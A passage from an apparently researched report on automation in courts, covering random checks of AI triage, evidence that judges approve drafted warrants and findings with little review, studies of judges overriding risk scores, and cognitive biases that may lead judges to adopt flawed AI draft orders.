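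When a check of *n* files finds no errors, statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the error rate could still be. They find the error rate *p* at which such a check would find no errors only 5% of the time by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

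If a check of 300 unflagged files finds no important cases, the upper limit on the share of important cases in the unflagged pile is 1%, or 85 cases. A system that missed 85 important cases and captured 450 would have missed about one in six. The clean check is compatible with that result, and also with a system that missed none.

Repeating the check narrows the range. If a court checked 300 files from each month's new pile and found nothing in a year, it would have 3,600 clean files, and the limit would fall to about 0.08%, or seven cases in each month's pile. The court could combine the months only if the software, the threshold and the mix of cases stayed much the same.

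The calculation also assumes that the checker always recognises an important case. If the checker recognises only seven in ten, the chance of a clean result in the original example rises from 17% to 29%. A court can test its checkers with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the material.

### Safeguards for triage

The random check should cover whichever group of cases gets less attention. In a system that flags cases for full review, that group is the unflagged cases; in Victor, it is the appeals that staff have matched to a theme and are about to return. Someone has to read each sampled file in full, because a summary may omit the same fact that the software missed. At 20 minutes a file, 300 files take 100 hours. Checking cases just below the threshold may find more mistakes per hour, but it cannot show how common mistakes are in the whole group.

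Salomão and colleagues mention human validation of Victor's and Athos's results but not random checks, although the courts may do such checks without publicising them. The Supremo Tribunal Federal told Coelho that it stores Victor's inferences, so it could probably check a random sample of past appeals.

Judges should set the threshold because it involves a choice about which errors matter more, and a software supplier has no authority to make that choice for the court. Suppose lowering the threshold in the worked example would flag another 1,000 cases and capture 30 more of the important ones. Judges would have to read about 33 extra files for each important case they gained. That may be too many if a missed case means a short delay in a debt claim, but well worth it if a missed case means nobody reads an application for urgent protection.

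If courts published the threshold and the known error rates, outsiders could challenge the choice of threshold. Courts that worry about lawyers learning to write filings that trigger a flag could publish both figures without listing the words or features the software looks for.

Colombia's Constitutional Court also publishes the criteria for its human selection process, which include a new legal question, an urgent need to protect a right and a possible breach of the court's own precedents. It adopted the current rules in 2015, after one of its justices was accused of taking bribes to influence which cases it selected. The court names the criteria behind each selection but does not have to explain why it left a case out, and most people affected by triage have their cases left out.

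Colombia also comes closest to giving parties a right to ask for re-routing. Anyone can ask the two justices to consider a case. If they decline to select it, any justice of the court, the Attorney General, the Ombudsman or the state's legal defence agency has 15 days to ask them to reconsider. The parties cannot appeal the refusal. Derechos Digitales reproduces an entry from an August 2020 order in which the court selected a case after the legal defence agency intervened. The claimant was the state pension administrator, so the example does not show that the procedure works for people without official backing.

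A party can use a right to human review only if they know how the court has routed their case. The tenant would need a plain-language notice that the court was treating the claim as undefended and that they could ask a person to look again. Even then, people without lawyers would probably use the right less often, so it cannot replace random checks.

Courts can also hide the label until the judge or analyst has formed a view. An analyst using Victor would read the appeal, write down a theme and then see the software's suggestion. Any disagreement would prompt a second look. This saves little reading time, but a court could do it for a random tenth of cases and compare the results with the rest. If analysts chose the same theme as Victor 97% of the time when they could see its suggestion and 88% when they could not, the label would probably be influencing them. The Supremo Tribunal Federal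 could test its statement that staff analyse appeals in the same way with and without Victor by making this comparison.

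## How often judges approve documents that others have drafted

A court could count how often judges sign the AI drafts they receive without changing them. Neither the Superior Tribunal de Justiça's account of Logos nor the published accounts of the pilots in Los Angeles and Riverside County include that figure. The closest measurements come from judges signing documents written by police officers in Utah and prosecutors in Texas.

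### Search warrants in Utah

A search warrant is a judge's written permission for the police to search a person, place or device. To apply for one, an officer swears to a written statement of the facts, called an affidavit. The judge then decides whether the affidavit shows probable cause, which is a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The target of the search almost never knows about the application, so nobody argues against it.

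Officers in Utah apply for search warrants through a statewide electronic system. The officer chooses a template with standard wording, then fills in the facts, the officer's own qualifications, and the people, places and things to search. The judge on call receives an alert, opens the affidavit, and refuses the application or approves it by submitting a warrant that the system has already mostly filled in. As with the finished order in the rent claim, approving the warrant takes less effort than changing it.

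*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers made between March 2017 and January 2020. The 119 judges and magistrates who reviewed them approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually, or 90% and 97% if applications that officers withdrew are included.

The system records, to the second, when the officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. As far as the authors know, only Utah records when the judge opens the application. Without that time, a researcher cannot distinguish a judge who read for an hour from one who was busy for 57 minutes and then read for three.

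| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean, without extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

*Times are in minutes and seconds. The means leave out 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours.*

Half of all warrant reviews took about three minutes or less, and 3,684 (11%) took no more than a minute. Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, although in principle they could be quicker, since a judge can refuse a warrant over one missing element but must find every element to approve it. The researchers think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only when something looks wrong.

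De Figueiredo and colleagues compared review times with the length of the approved affidavits to see whether three minutes is enough to read one. The median affidavit had 979 words. An average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute and would need about four minutes to read it, although lawyers probably read legal documents faster. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

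Judges objected that they do not need to read every word of an affidavit. The objection is reasonable, because about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other background. The researchers used a language model to pick out the facts, which came to a median of 465 words, or two minutes' reading at an average pace. The median review time therefore does not prove that a typical review was inadequate. The fastest reviews are harder to defend, because the affidavits that judges approved within a minute were about as long as the rest.

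The correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it was also almost zero, at 0.069 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading". That probably overstates the problem, because the data include approvals that stayed open for up to 43 hours, even with the most extreme cases excluded, and a few such values can hide a pattern among ordinary reviews. When the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of warrant, every 600 extra words added about a minute. Judges did therefore spend longer on longer affidavits, but at a pace closer to scanning for key words than to reading.

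Simple cases do not explain how quickly judges approved applications. Judges described applications for blood tests in drink-driving cases as formulaic and urgent, and they approved these faster, in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. But leaving out the blood-test applications raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Leaving out resubmitted applications raised it by three seconds, and leaving out affidavits that closely matched another one lowered it slightly.

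Individual judges differed widely. Some approved nearly every application while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%, and in one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. This suggests that at least some judges were doing more than signing. But individual judges' approval rates are less certain than the statewide rate. The state's records did not identify the judge who refused an application, so de Figueiredo and colleagues had to infer it from patterns in the on-call shifts. Police officers also told them that they sometimes held an application until a judge they preferred came on duty, which would raise that judge's approval rate if they held back the weaker applications.

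### What the approved warrants contained

Speed matters less if the applications were sound, so the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. Several had little basis for probable cause. One authorised DNA swabs from two people after officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, although the affidavit did not explain what the DNA would show. Another let police search everyone living in a house when the evidence concerned one internet subscriber. Many more had less serious faults, such as a missing address or confusing language, usually because the judge had kept the officer's wording.

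The researchers then read 40 of the 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The supporting affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". Either the officer or the software had put the details in the wrong fields, and the warrant named neither the phone's owner nor a place to search. On its face, it allowed police to take anyone's rose gold iPhone. The four sentences of facts at the end of the affidavit did include a name. The authors think the mistake was probably harmless in practice, but a judge who had read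 the short warrant before approving it should have noticed it.

The paper describes these faults without counting them, so the samples do not give an error rate. It also lists four limitations of the study as a whole. The researchers had the text of approved applications only, so they could not compare these with the ones judges refused. They also had no independent standard for how long a review should take or how many applications deserved approval. Officers who know what judges require may submit few bad applications, in which case even a careful judge would approve nearly all the applications. The recorded times include interruptions, so they are upper limits on the time judges spent reading. Finally, the state's data may contain errors.

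### The Utah judiciary's reply

The Utah Judiciary disputed the study in a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had pointed out problems with the method and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the authors had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested. It also said its own data showed that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

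An average review time of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. If a judge reviews nine warrants in three minutes each and leaves a tenth warrant open for 93 minutes, the average is 12 minutes and the median is three. The study's average was 22 minutes 45 seconds for all reviews, or about nine minutes without the 17 longest. KSL NewsRadio mistakenly described the three-minute median as an average. To contradict the study, the judiciary would need to publish its own median, or the share of reviews that took less than a minute.

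The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the quoted statement does not specify the inaccuracies. According to the study, some judges reported that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review. If logging back in restarted the clock, the recorded times would be too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they acknowledge that their version of the data would probably not show it. The state, which runs the system, is better placed to check. Even if some clocks restarted, that would not change the approval rates or explain the iPhone warrant.

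### Death penalty cases in Harris County

The Utah study measured time but could not compare a judge's text with a rejected alternative. *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) compared documents that prosecutors had drafted with the ones that judges signed in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, though it did not measure time.

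People sentenced to death in Texas can challenge the conviction or sentence with evidence the jury never heard, for example by arguing that their trial lawyer failed to investigate. The challenge goes back to the court that convicted them. Each side submits proposed findings, a numbered list of statements about the facts and the law. The judge then issues the court's findings and recommends a result to the state's highest criminal court, which usually accepts both.

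Researchers obtained complete records for 191 contested sets of findings since 1995, some of them from the same case. In 183 sets, or 96%, the judge adopted every one of the prosecutors' proposed findings word for word. In 167 of those, the judge signed the prosecutors' document without changing its heading, so the court's official findings still had a title such as "State's Proposed Findings of Fact". Of the 40 judges whose full record the researchers could establish, 34 had never changed or rejected a proposed finding. The researchers could confirm only 25 live hearings, although the cases often depended on which witness to believe.

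In the other 16 sets, the judges made cosmetic changes. The findings in Dexter Johnson's case were titled "The Trial Court's Findings" but otherwise matched the prosecutors' text, including a mistake in the numbering. A court that counted edited drafts would have included this one.

Judges often signed very soon after the prosecutors filed. In the case of a prisoner named Bill Gates, prosecutors filed 105 proposed findings on March 18, 2008, and the judge adopted them all the next day. Another judge adopted 169 findings on the day they were filed, in a case whose record included a four-day hearing. In Ray Freeney's case, the judge signed 13 days before the deadline for submissions, and the defence had not yet sent its own version. Another judge mistakenly signed the prosecutors' findings in a colleague's case, and the colleague later signed an identical copy.

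These intervals are weaker evidence than Utah's timestamps, because a judge may have seen a draft before anyone filed it. In Roger McGowen's case, the judge signed six days before the prosecutors' version reached the court file. The files also contained sticky notes suggesting that prosecutors sometimes gave drafts to judges directly. In one, the writer told a clerk not to send the document up because "I will give judge a copy". This private contact may have given judges more time to read the drafts, but it also excluded the defence.

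Errors left in the adopted documents are better evidence of poor review. In Anthony Medina's case, the judge adopted 254 findings that misspelled the name of one of Medina's trial lawyers throughout. The findings also relied on the other lawyer's statement that the defence had deliberately left out records of Medina's good behaviour in jail because such arguments do not impress juries. The trial transcript shows that the defence did argue that Medina had behaved well in jail, and that the prosecution objected because there was no evidence for it. Marcus, who co-wrote the study, represents Medina in federal court and so has an interest in how the case looks, but anyone can check the transcript.

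The judge in Steven Butler's case did not take a second look even when a higher court asked for one. Butler argued that he had an intellectual disability, which would have barred his execution. The judge rejected this, relying heavily on a psychologist who later agreed, in a disciplinary settlement, to stop evaluating death row prisoners for intellectual disability. The higher court sent the case back for reconsideration. The judge asked only the prosecutors for new findings and signed what they sent, which was largely the old text with the word "credible" removed from references to the psychologist's statement.

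A judge who adopts a document word for word may have studied it and agreed with all of it, and prosecutors may have been right in most of these cases. But they had proposed 21,275 findings across the 191 sets, many of them on disputed facts, and careful readers are unlikely to have found so little to correct. The result was also wrong in at least one case, that of Martin Draughon. Federal courts later held that his trial lawyer should have presented evidence that the fatal bullet had ricocheted, and that the state courts had been unreasonable to decide otherwise.

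### How far this applies to AI drafts

The judges in both studies had reason to be suspicious of the drafts, because they knew that the police officer wanted the search and the prosecutor wanted to keep the conviction. A draft from the court's own software has no obvious side, so a judge may read it less warily. It may also deserve more trust if it sets out both parties' arguments fairly. Trial judges in Harris County had no law clerks to help them write long findings, and a neutral draft could have given them an alternative to the prosecutors' version.

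Drafts by a judge's own law clerks would be a closer comparison, because clerks also work for the court and have no stake in the result, but neither study covers them. Judges might approve clerks' drafts just as often, but for better reasons, such as having discussed the case with the clerk beforehand.

Software also makes different errors from officers and prosecutors. Officers ask for searches that are too broad, and prosecutors leave out or play down what helps the defence. A judge who has learned to spot these faults will not necessarily notice an invented case or a document that the software's search missed. Officers, unlike software, also swear that their affidavits are true. A judge who sees the same officer repeatedly can learn how far to trust them, but an update can change the kinds of mistakes that software makes.

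AI drafts can also arrive in far greater numbers. The average judge in the Utah study reviewed 281 applications in almost three years. Judges at the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, who average about 95 decisions a day each, decide that many cases in about three days. Warrants are urgent and require only probable cause, so a quick decision is easier to justify for a warrant than for a final judgment. Neither reason applied to the Harris County findings, but judges still signed them with few or no changes.

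For these reasons, neither study can be used to predict the approval rate for AI drafts. But both show that judges approved other people's drafts at very high rates, and sometimes missed obvious errors, before courts had drafting systems. Brief review is also older than electronic warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings in the United States and found that the median length was two minutes and 12 seconds. Courts that adopt AI drafting may therefore be adding more drafts to a review process that was already weak.

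## How often judges overrule risk scores, and whether it helps

Judges in Utah and Harris County approved nearly everything that police officers and prosecutors drafted for them, but judges who receive risk scores often overrule them. A risk score uses the records of people with similar histories to estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as miss a court date or commit another crime. Many courts attach a recommendation to the score, such as release without payment, which the judge can reject.

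Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk-scoring tools, most of it from the United States, and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Most of the tools are simple checklists that add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. The review cites an analysis of six bail tools with accuracy scores from 0.64 to 0.73. The accuracy score is the chance that a tool rates a person who went on to misbehave as riskier than one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and the tools do only somewhat better, so a judge who disagrees with one may well be right.

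### The Public Safety Assessment trial

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court. After an arrest there, a court commissioner (called a judge in most of the studies) chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court and costs nothing. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal history to rate their risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

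In the trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers could add information about the person's job, family or record.

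The first 12 months produced 1,891 cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions in these cases with the PSA's recommendations, including the ones the judge never saw.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
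| Cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendations in about 75% of cases with a printout and 70% of cases where the recommendation was kept in the clerk's office. Providing the PSA therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi misreport the 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it. The approval rate for AI drafts is also a weak measure of influence, since a judge would have reached many of the same results alone.

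The judge rejected harsh recommendations much more often than lenient ones. Among the cases where the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, they gave a signature bond in 162 of the 335 (48%) where it recommended cash bail, but required cash bail in only 70 of the 613 (11%) where it recommended a signature bond. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in the cases where they saw the PSA and the same number in the cases where they didn't, so the PSA seems to have had more effect on who had to pay than on how many people did.

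A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin suggests how the PSA could influence close cases. The prosecution wanted a man accused of attacking his fiancée to post $300, and the defence asked for a signature bond. After hearing both sides, the commissioner said, "I think it's a close call," and chose the signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

The judge's mistakes are difficult to count because nobody knows how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues addressed this by using the random assignment, which should give both groups about the same share of people who would miss court on a signature bond. If more people in the PSA group got a signature bond and missed court, the judge was too lenient more often in that group. If fewer people in the PSA group got a signature bond and turned up, the judge must have demanded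 cash from more people who would have turned up without paying it.

In the counts Imai and colleagues published, 218 people got signature bonds and missed court when the judge didn't have the PSA, compared with 221 when the judge did, a rise of 0.2 percentage points. The number who got signature bonds and appeared fell from 487 to 484, a drop of 0.6 points. Together, these changes raised the judge's error rate by about 0.8 points, which is well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis, which also covered new crimes and violent crimes, found no significant change in errors either.

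They also estimated that if the court had followed every recommendation, it would have demanded cash from substantially more people who would have behaved well without it. The judge's own judgement was therefore useful, but they found no evidence that seeing the PSA made the judge better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA had a modest but statistically significant effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available, compared with 58% without it. The lawyers could see the PSA too, so part of this difference may have come from their arguments.

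These changes made no measurable difference to later outcomes. About 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Griffin and colleagues think this was probably because the PSA was poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones and because bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have behaved differently under a different type of bail. If so, even perfect use of the score could have prevented few crimes, so the unchanged crime rate is weak evidence about how well the commissioners used it.

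### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score statewide in July 2002 to keep low-risk people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences out of jail or prison. If someone scored below a cutoff, the front page of the sentencing worksheet had a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge could ignore the box and sentence within the usual guidelines without explaining why in writing.

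In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. To test whether the recommendation influenced judges, they compared people just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score's influence on sentences appeared to decline over time. The study found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, and the overall incarceration rate for these offences did not change.

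Judges departed from the score in consistent ways, most clearly for young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people scored as high risk, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4 points. A judge who is lenient because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old has not made a mistake about risk, though many of these departures would count as errors if sentences were judged only by how well they prevent crime. In the 2024 published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

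Other departures from the score made sentencing less fair. In the courts where the score had the most influence, the gap between sentences for black and white defendants grew after they began using it. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, but judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

Calling all of these departures judicial overrides is a simplification. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence already agreed between the prosecutor and defence, who could both see the risk score while negotiating. About 30% of people who seemed eligible for a score never received one. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges were divided about the scores and that their use of them was "highly variable".

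### Which judges gain by overriding

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether overrides improve bail decisions in a US city. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness in their overrides.

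The researchers then collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges picked out the useful parts. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people, and the explanation for their success is tentative.

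This result seems to conflict with Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. But the two studies covered different tools in different places. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared all of the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, while Angelova and colleagues focused on what judges achieved by overriding the algorithm. Neither result supports a general rule that judges do better or worse than algorithms.

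### Why a high override rate proves little

An override shows that the judge did not simply defer to the recommendation, but it can still make the decision worse. Suppose three judges each receive 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each case has only two possible decisions.

| Judge | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
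|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 20 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Overrides 10 after careful review | 10 | 8 | 2 | 14 |

The judge with the most overrides makes the most mistakes. A court that set a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping would reward that judge over a careful one. Judges could also easily meet such a target without reading anything.

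Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of review. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Releasing a defendant who then offended had become politically riskier, while the judges' ability to assess a case file presumably stayed the same.

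### The case that fears of automation bias are overstated

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that this research should calm fears of judges deferring to machines. In Dane County, the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, and errors did not increase. In Virginia, the score's influence appeared to weaken over the years, though we would expect it to grow if judges were getting used to letting the tool decide. Departures in favour of young people suggest that judges kept pursuing their own idea of a just sentence. These patterns would be hard to explain if judges tended to accept whatever a computer recommended.

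This is good evidence that judges don't defer to all automated advice, but weaker evidence that they are free of automation bias. The error rate in Dane County didn't change, but the PSA could have led the judge to make some new mistakes while helping the judge avoid others. Averages can also obscure a strong influence in close cases, such as the 13-point difference among people who scored 5.

The review may also understate how much some tools have changed decisions. It describes the combined result of 22 earlier studies, an odds ratio for incarceration of 0.63, as "small". An effect of that size would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, which is a large change for a court. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller, but they are poor evidence that it is.

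According to the review, high-quality studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. The review excluded research on software that generates documents. Its conclusions therefore apply to judges who receive a number or a short recommendation, and may not hold for those who receive a finished order.

### Why judges may treat drafts differently

A risk score saves the judge almost no work. In Dane County, the commissioner had to read the police account, hear the lawyers and announce a decision with or without a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report. Choosing cash bail took no longer than choosing a signature bond. By the time commissioners had to decide, they had usually heard enough to form a view, and the PSA offered little reasoning that could change it.

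A judge only has to sign the draft order in the rent claim to approve it, but rejecting it means writing a new one or asking someone else to. The draft also gives reasons, which may persuade a judge who had no view of the case before reading them. Omissions are harder to spot in a finished order than in a nine-factor checklist, where a judge can easily think of something missing, such as a new job.

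Some evidence suggests that the form of the advice matters. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. A complete draft order might influence judges more than a brief recommendation does.

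Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame for mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suggest something similar for sex offence cases in Virginia, where sentences unexpectedly fell after the state introduced a separate risk score. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. An AI draft could offer similar protection, but probably very little to a judge who signs one containing invented cases.

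Judges may defer more to drafts than to scores, but this is still a hypothesis. The very high approval rates in Utah and Harris County are consistent with it, but people wrote those drafts. The hypothesis could also be wrong, because written reasons give a judge something to check, and a flawed argument may be easier to reject than an unexplained number.

### An experiment to test the difference

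A court could test the hypothesis with closed cases in which experienced judges agree on the correct result. Researchers would give other judges one of four randomly chosen versions of each file: one with no suggestion, one with a one-line recommendation, one with a recommendation and reasons, or one with a complete order ready to sign. The last three versions of a file would contain the same suggested result, which would be wrong in some files. Judges would work under their normal time limits.

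The version without a suggestion would show how often judges reach the wrong result unaided, much as the cases without a printout did in Dane County. If the hypothesis is right, judges would adopt more wrong results presented as complete orders than as single lines. Researchers would also need to record how often judges rejected correct suggestions, since a judge who rejected every suggestion would also avoid the wrong ones.

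A fifth version could help separate the effect of the saved work from the effect of the draft's reasons. The judge would receive the same complete order but could reject it with one click, leaving staff to write the replacement. If judges then caught more of the wrong orders, the effort of writing a new one was probably part of the problem. If they caught no more, a more likely cause would be the draft's reasoning or the lack of time to read the file.

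The experiment would not have to be very large. If judges adopted 40% of the wrong one-line recommendations and 55% of the wrong complete orders, researchers would need about 170 wrong suggestions in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-four judges who each saw five wrong suggestions per version would provide that many, but researchers would need somewhat more because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar. Judges who know they are in an experiment may also read more carefully than usual, so the error rates would probably be lower than in live cases.

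## Why reviewers miss errors, and how many they catch

An experiment with complete draft orders would show how often judges adopt a wrong one. Existing research suggests why a conscientious judge might adopt one. The judge may trust the software over the evidence, stay close to a number in the draft, look mainly for support for its conclusion, stop concentrating because most drafts are correct, or mistake good writing for sound reasoning. Researchers have demonstrated the influence of numbers in experiments with sitting judges. For the other causes, most of the experimental evidence comes from lay people, students or people in other professions.

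The best figures on how many errors reviewers catch come from Los Angeles. Researchers there audited judgments the county court had granted, then gave most of the same files to law students, some with AI assistance.

### Trusting the software over the evidence

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested automation bias by giving people advice that contradicted the evidence. In the first, 150 Spanish adults each judged three criminal cases. For each case they read seven witness statements that all leaned towards guilt or all leaned towards innocence. A supposed AI system also rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgement, and the rest gave their judgement first.

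People who saw the wrong rating first judged less accurately than those who had considered the same kind of evidence without a rating, so case difficulty cannot explain the difference. But the participants were not judges, seven short statements are much easier to assess than a case file, and each person saw only one wrong rating. The Dane County trial also showed that people who decide cases for a living do not always defer.

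Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment on prescribing medicines in which errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient.

They also cite RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem. A high-risk rating can be useful even if most people who receive it never reoffend, as long as reoffending is rarer among everyone else. Officials also agreed with low-risk ratings, most of which may have been right.

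### Staying close to a number

People estimating an amount tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for anchoring and four other common errors of judgement, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* describes a hypothetical case in which the defendant made a clearly meritless request to dismiss a claim, arguing that it was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for the court to hear it. Judges who read about the request set compensation about 29% lower than judges who did not, though the number should have made no difference.

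*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) later reported experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to set them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation when they knew the law capped damages, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a "court TV show" also influenced them.

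Experience does not seem to prevent anchoring. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), legal professionals moved their sentences towards a number even when they had thrown the dice that produced it. The number appeared to make them think of arguments that supported it, which suggests that an anchor can change how someone reads the case as well as the sentence they choose.

In the rent claim, the draft order states how much the tenant owes. A judge who suspects the figure is too high may take a little off it instead of working out the debt from two years of bank statements. A competing figure from the tenant might not solve the problem. The anchoring researchers wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that people tend to focus on one of the available numbers.

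These experiments used short hypothetical cases, and judges in real disputes have more information and more reason to take care. Anchoring also applies most directly to sums of money and criminal sentences. It helps explain why a judge might accept an inflated debt, but not why they would accept a draft's statement that the tenant has no defence.

### Confirming a conclusion already on the page

Judges who read a finished draft before they read the file already have a conclusion in mind when they turn to the file. They may then notice the documents that support it and overlook the ones that don't.

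Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to check long answers written by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could research the questions online. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The same thing happened in a group that also received a structured checking guide written by GPT-4. Similarly, a judge could look up three authorities to test a draft, find that they fit, and become more confident in signing an order that is wrong.

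In a separate study with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tried a remedy in which some participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

The participants were not experts in the subjects they were checking. A judge knows the law and can often tell when an argument is weak, but this expertise may offer only limited protection. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) reviews research on bias in judges, including a tendency to interpret evidence as confirming what they already believe. That research concerns beliefs that judges form themselves, so it does not show how strongly an AI draft would affect them.

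Some judges hope that AI will reduce the problem. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 UK judges, including five Supreme Court justices. One judge pointed out that a person searching documents already half expects a particular answer, while the software searches without that expectation. Schlegel, also a judge, disagrees in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warning that a question often reveals the expected conclusion and that the tool then tends to build an argument for it. Both could be right, since a judge can ask a neutral question or a leading one. In the rent claim, "Does the file contain any defence?" is a better question than "Why should the landlord win?"

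### Losing concentration when errors are rare

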